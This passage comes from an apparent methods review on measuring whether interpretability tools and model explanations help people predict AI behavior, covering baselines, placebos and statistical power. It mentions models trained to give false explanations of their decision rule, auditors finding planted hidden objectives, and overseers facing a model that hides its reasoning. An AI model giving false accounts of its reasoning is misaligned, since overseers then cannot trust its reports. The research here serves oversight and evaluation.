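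The researchers wanted to avoid what they call the *elicitation confounder*. If an auditor could discover the rule by asking the model, an interpretability tool may get credit for information that was available anyway. They therefore trained some models to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation and some to give none. These are the accuracies for several kinds of extra information:

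| Added to the ten decisions | No explanation training | Truthful | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Nothing, but a program that knows the type of rule | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

Relevance patching, which estimates how much each fact affected the decision, was the best interpretability tool. Most of the others did not reliably help. When the model's stated reasons were truthful, they were more useful than any tool.

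The program in the last row, which was not a language model, received only the ten decisions. It had built-in knowledge that every rule was a decision tree, a short series of questions about the facts, and it made predictions by combining the votes of all the trees it found that fit the examples. It achieved about half of the best tool's improvement with the first two kinds of model and nearly all of it with the third. A correct expectation about the *kind* of rule a model follows can therefore help almost as much as looking inside the model. However, real auditors rarely have such precise knowledge, and the program might have improved further with the tool.

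*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied behavior that nobody had planted. The researchers searched responses from the model Gemma, mostly to real users' requests, for unexpected behavior and then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in one of 30.

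AI predictors read the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change how often the behavior occurred. Their score was how often they rated a randomly chosen edit that mattered above one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1. Without tools, three leading models scored between 0.79 and 0.82. None of the three interpretability tools improved any of these scores, and one lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 0.793 to 0.654.

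That harmful tool was the same kind that had helped auditors find the objective Marks and others planted. A planted objective can add something to a model's activations that is absent from the conversation, such as a reference to reward models in a discussion of recipes. But the causes of Gemma's behavior were usually in the prompt, where the predictor could already read them. The tool's descriptions often mentioned both the cause and the behavior, but they explicitly connected the two for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

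Karvonen and colleagues tested whether an interpretability tool suggests causes that nobody would have thought of without it. They took four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used their tool to explain a model's behavior. They described each behavior to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause and asked for five guesses, ten times per model. For every case and both models, the cause the tool had found was among the first three guesses in at least six of the ten attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, so the descriptions may have made the causes easier to guess. An auditor would still have to test the guesses to find out which one is right.

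## How to subtract the baseline when testing a method

If an auditor would have guessed the cause of a model's behavior anyway, a tool that points to that cause adds little. To find out how much a method adds, researchers have to compare its users with people who worked without it, and they have to plan the comparison before they collect any answers. The plan has six steps:

1. Fix the behavior that people will predict.
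2. Choose the comparison groups.
3. Choose the test items.
4. Measure every group in the same way.
5. Subtract the baseline.
6. Report how uncertain the difference is.

### Fix the behavior

Before researchers can score a claim such as "people understand the model better", they need to list the possible answers, define what counts as correct, and describe the inputs that the result should apply to. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) adds that each outcome needs a value. In its medical example, a biopsy that finds a disease scores 1, a needless biopsy scores 0, and skipping the biopsy scores something in between.

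They also suggest that, before designing an explanation, researchers estimate how well an ideal decision-maker would do with all the information about each case and compare this with the score from always choosing the best single action. If the two scores are close, no explanation could help much.

It's also worth testing methods on tasks other than prediction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also proposes asking people to find the cause of a model's error or suggest a fix. A method can help people with one task but not another. For example, the word lists for BERT helped people change its labels but not predict them.

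### Choose the comparison groups

Each comparison answers a different question:

| Compare the method's users with | To find out whether |
|---|---|
| Chance | they did better than random guessing |
| A simple rule | they did better than a fixed strategy that uses no explanation |
| People's own answers to the task | they did better than they would by solving the task and assuming the model agrees |
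| People who see only the input | the method adds to intuition |
| People who see examples of the model's behavior | the method adds to experience with the model |
| People who see a placebo explanation | the content of the explanation matters |
| Users of a rival method | this method is the better choice |

The group that sees only the input provides the no-explanation baseline. The comparison with people's own answers needs a group that does the task without trying to predict the model, as in the experiment where people answered "What is this?" about adversarial images.

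*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of baseline matters. A program forecast a household's weekly electricity use, and language models wrote explanations of its forecasts. Two language models, standing in for readers, then judged how large each forecast's error was, choosing from four ranges. With the explanations, they were right 47.9% of the time, far above the 25% expected from guessing. But they were right 45.0% of the time without explanations, and 45.8% with explanations written for a different week.

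Always predicting an error between 5% and 15% would have done better than all of them, because the error was in that range for 29 of the 60 forecasts (48.3%).

Testing an explanation against a placebo can show that much of its benefit doesn't come from its content. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Highlighting the words that mattered to an AI model raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7. The choice of words may therefore account for only about three points of the improvement, and the margins of error are wide enough that it could account for none.

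A placebo explanation is even more important when researchers measure user satisfaction. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that nearly any explanation that isn't obviously false will satisfy users more than no explanation, so almost every method looks good compared with a control group that gets no explanation.

### Choose the items

Testing people on a random sample of the inputs a model receives in ordinary use estimates how accurately they predict it in that setting. But if the model is right 95% of the time, 100 random inputs will include only about five errors. Poché and colleagues therefore recommend adding more inputs that the model gets wrong. This shows differences in what people know about the particular model, but the average score no longer estimates how accurately they predict it in ordinary use.

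Researchers can partly correct for this by scoring people's predictions separately on the model's errors and on its correct outputs, then weighting the two scores by how common each kind of output is in ordinary use. The correction assumes that people would make the same predictions in the test as in ordinary use. They may not, because someone who knows that half the test items are errors will expect errors more often.

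It is also useful to separate the items where intuition is right from those where it is wrong. Suppose that people predict a model's output for 100 items, first without an explanation and then with one:

| Items | Number | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intuition right | 70 | 70 | 61 |
| Intuition wrong | 30 | 0 | 12 |
| All | 100 | 70 | 73 |

The explanation corrected 12 wrong guesses and made nine right ones wrong, for an overall gain of three points. Another explanation might correct three guesses and introduce no new errors, for the same gain. The first would be more useful to someone looking for surprising behavior, but someone who must avoid new mistakes would prefer the second.

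Researchers shouldn't sort the items by the same answers that they later compare. If people flip a coin for each of 100 two-option items and then do it again, about half of the answers that were wrong the first time will be right the second time. That looks like a 50% repair rate, although nobody learned anything. Researchers can avoid this problem by sorting the items with a separate pilot group's answers, counting intuition as right on an item if most of that group predicted it correctly.

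The electricity study includes a real example of why the separation matters. In another of its experiments, Lukassen and colleagues distorted the recent consumption figures for half of the items, so that the forecasts for those weeks were unreliable. The language models had to say whether each forecast was reliable:

| Items | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
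| Ordinary weeks | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Distorted weeks | 30.0% | 15.0% |

The explanations made the language models answer "reliable" more often for both distorted and undistorted weeks, so the models detected only half as many bad forecasts. If one week in 20 were distorted in ordinary use, overall accuracy would still rise from about 92% to 94%, and a researcher who reported only overall accuracy would recommend the explanations.

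### Measure and subtract

All groups should see the same screen layout, have the same time and pass the same attention checks. They should also have to answer every question. Hong and Roth let the language models in their study decline to guess, and counted this as a wrong answer. In one condition, GPT-3.5's accuracy at predicting GPT-4 rose from 47.6% to 80.7% when it saw GPT-4's reasoning. But GPT-3.5 had also become more willing to guess, and did so for 91.4% of the questions instead of 56.6%. When it did guess, its accuracy rose only from 84.3% to 88.2%. If a coin flip had replaced each refusal, the gain would have been about 16 points, not 33. (The volunteers in the same study always had to choose yes or no.)

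The next step is to subtract. In the occlusion experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, people who saw feature visualizations were right 67% of the time about which hidden patch mattered less to a unit. The size of the gain depends on the comparison. The last column divides each difference by the largest difference that was possible, as the normalized gain does:

| Comparison | Its score | Difference | Share of the possible gain |
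|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | 17 points | 34% |
| No reference images | 60% | 7 points | 17.5% |
| Best simple rules | 63% | 4 points | about 11% |
| Other reference images | 66–67% | 0–1 points | 0–3% |

All four rows are correct, but only the second measures what the visualizations added to intuition. One of the "best simple rules" was to choose the copy where the main object was less hidden.

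### Report the uncertainty

Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and accept a 5% risk of finding one when there is none. If two separate groups have true accuracies of $p_1$ and $p_2$, each group has to give about

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

independent answers. (The 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the standard values for a two-sided 5% test and 80% power.) To detect the difference between 60% and 67%, researchers need about 740 answers per group. To detect the difference between 61.4% and 63.4%, the accuracies of Hong and Roth's volunteers without and with explanations, they need about 9,200. Hong and Roth had 700 in each condition. With that many answers from separate groups, the improvement of two points would have a 95% interval from about −3 to +7.

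#### Repeated answers

Answers from one person are not fully independent, because a careful person tends to do well on every question. If each person gives $m$ answers and the correlation between them is $\rho$, the required number of answers grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With 18 answers per person and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 1.85. Each group then needs about 1,370 answers instead of 740, or 76 people instead of 41 or 42.

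The same applies to several answers about one item. In one of the electricity experiments, Lukassen and colleagues collected 330 judgments, but these covered only 55 weeks, some of them much harder to judge than others. Using a statistical model that estimates a separate difficulty for each week, they found that explanations could have multiplied the odds of a correct answer by anything from 0.75 to 4.61. Adding new weeks would have narrowed this range more than collecting more judgments about the same weeks.

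#### The same people with and without explanations

Researchers can avoid some of this cost by testing each person both with and without explanations, since differences in skill then cancel out. If people answer the same questions twice, what matters is how many answers change. For a two-point improvement in which 10% of the answers change, about 2,000 questions answered twice would be enough, compared with 9,200 answers in each of two separate groups. (This again ignores the correlation between one person's answers.)

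But some of the improvement in Hong and Roth's volunteers may have come from practice. To measure this effect, researchers could have a second group answer twice without explanations, then subtract that group's improvement from the first group's.

Randomizing the order also helps, but only partly, because people can't forget an explanation. If it taught them something general about the model, their later answers without explanations will be too good to serve as a baseline. Separate groups are safer for such explanations, while testing the same people with and without explanations works better when each explanation concerns a single case. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment that tests the same people both ways. The experiment randomizes the conditions, keeps the screen layout constant and adjusts for the dataset, the size of the model's error and each analyst's experience.

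#### Finding no difference

A small study that finds no significant difference hasn't shown that the explanations are useless. Lukassen and colleagues decided in advance which effects were too small to matter, roughly five percentage points in either direction at a baseline of 40%. They would have concluded that there was practically no effect if the probability that the effect fell in that range was at least 95%. When they compared language models given an explanation and all the supporting data with models given neither, the probability was 34.8%.

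The baseline is also uncertain. In two of the experiments, the language models did the same task with the same kinds of information and no written explanation, but they were right 41.7% of the time in one and 45.0% in the other. This 3.3-point gap is larger than the 2.9 points that real explanations added to the 45.0% baseline.

### Objections to subtraction

The difference between a method's score and the baseline doesn't show how much improvement was possible. Normalized gain corrects for this only if perfect accuracy is achievable, so researchers should publish both scores and, where they can, an estimate of the ceiling. Guo and colleagues did this for a simulated audit in which Qwen3-14B judged whether a model had learned from toxic comments. Qwen3-14B could see up to five of the model's most important sparse autoencoder features. Three features contained nearly all the information needed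 for the best possible score, but they raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy by only two points, and five raised it by four. The difference alone would have suggested that the features were uninformative, when the low gain actually came from how Qwen3-14B used them.

Explanations may also replace intuition instead of adding to it. In the occlusion experiment, people may have stopped asking which object looked important and just matched the picture to the visualizations. The seven-point gain would then understate how much information the visualizations contain. The subtraction is still valid, because a user who gives up a good intuition loses something, but it measures the effect of giving people the explanation rather than the amount of information in it.

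Giving up intuition can be sensible. If intuition is right 60% of the time, an explanation is right 67% of the time, and people can't tell when to trust one over the other, their best strategy is to always follow the explanation. They can do better than 67% only if they know when their intuition is more likely to be right.

Guo and colleagues measure how much an explanation could add by calculating the best score an algorithm could achieve given both the explanations and people's unaided answers. In an experiment where people judged whether product reviews were positive, most of the explanations added almost nothing by this measure. People who saw them also did no better, with scores changing by between −2 and +1 points. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend running a pilot without explanations before choosing explanations that contain what people are missing.

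#### Confirming a correct guess

Subtracting the baseline gives no credit to an explanation that confirms what someone already believed. Such an explanation can still help, because a person with good reasons for a prediction can act on it sooner and check less. Researchers can measure this benefit by asking people how likely they think their predictions are to be right.

Suppose someone predicts 80 of 100 outputs correctly and is 80% confident every time. Their average squared penalty is 0.16. With an explanation, they make the same predictions but are 95% confident in 60 of them, of which 57 are right, and 57.5% confident in the other 40, of which 23 are right. Their accuracy is unchanged, but their average penalty falls to about 0.13 because they can better tell which predictions to trust.

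Higher confidence is not a benefit by itself. In the electricity study, average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81 without an explanation, 3.95 with a real one and 3.90 with one about the wrong week. Confidence also rose when the answers were wrong.

#### Whose baseline?

Lay people, experts and language models start from different baselines, and an explanation that interpretability researchers understand may mean nothing to a doctor. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that such differences in expertise can distort results. A language model is also a poor substitute for a particular group of people. In Hong and Roth's study, a language model and the volunteers gave the same yes-or-no prediction only about 60% of the time, while random guessing would produce 50% agreement. Across the study, explanations raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by about 30 points and the stronger GPT-4.1's by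 about 15.

Subtracting a baseline is still worthwhile, but a result should name the people, the model version and the date, and a new model needs a new baseline. Zimmermann and colleagues gave each participant only one kind of reference image so that others could add new groups later without repeating the old ones. Anyone who adds a group years later should still repeat the group without reference images, because online workers also change over time.

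### An interpretability claim: feature visualizations show what activates a unit

The occlusion experiment tested this claim with an appropriate behavior, since someone who knows what activates a unit should be able to say which patch matters less. It had most of the comparison groups it needed, but the main one missing was a placebo group that saw visualizations of a different unit. That group could have passed the same practice questions as the others, which would have removed the difference in screening between people with and without reference images.

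The photographs and patch positions were extreme, so the result doesn't show how well people would predict the effect of an ordinary change to an ordinary picture.

Zimmermann and colleagues give margins of two standard errors, which are 4 points for the group with visualizations and 3 for the group without reference images. The 7-point difference therefore has a margin of about 5 points, so the true benefit could be from 2 to 12 points, or roughly 5% to 30% of the possible gain. Each group gave 900 answers, not much more than the 740 required if all answers were independent.

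Visualizations probably help people a little on this task. The stronger claim that they isolate causes better than photographs do is based on a difference of at most one percentage point. Researchers would need about 35,000 answers per group to detect a true difference between 66% and 67%, and an advantage that small would hardly matter to anyone choosing a method.

### An oversight claim: a model's explanations help overseers predict it

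*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested this claim with five language models as overseers. Each predicted a model's answer to one case after seeing that model's answer to a similar one. The model's explanations raised the overseers' accuracy by about 4 to 11 points, but only about one point of that gain depends on the model explaining *itself*. The source of the gain may not matter to an overseer, but it matters to anyone who treats the explanation as a report of the model's own reasoning.

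A useful simple rule is to predict that the model will give the same answer to both cases. If models repeat their answers in 80% of pairs, this rule is right 80% of the time, which is more often than any of the five overseers was right without explanations.

The paper's figures also show why repeated and changed answers need separate scores. Without explanations, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change for 38.8% of the repeated answers. With explanations, it did so for 20.4%, an improvement of 18.4 points. If a fraction $u$ of all answers were repeated, this improvement added $18.4u$ points to its overall accuracy, which rose by 11.9 points. The repeated answers account for the whole gain at $u = 0.65$, and if $u$ was higher, explanations must have made Qwen3-32B worse at predicting the changes. For Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest of the five, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 89%.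 An overseer probably needs the most help with changed answers, and a rise in overall accuracy doesn't show that explanations provide it.

With 7,000 pairs of cases, chance has little effect on the averages, but the choice of cases has a larger one. The average normalized gain varied widely across the seven datasets, and in a separate test it fell as the two cases became less alike. Rewording the instructions to the model had less effect, with three versions giving gains between 26% and 30%. For a new kind of question, the differences between datasets therefore indicate the uncertainty better than the narrow margins of error around each average.

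Testing whether the claim holds for human overseers requires groups of people, and Hong and Roth's 28 volunteers are too few to settle it. There was also no obvious benefit to a model in misleading people about heart disease or employees who might quit. The paper leaves open whether explanations would still help if a model were trying to hide its reasoning. To test that, researchers would need to separately score cases in which the model benefits from giving a false explanation.
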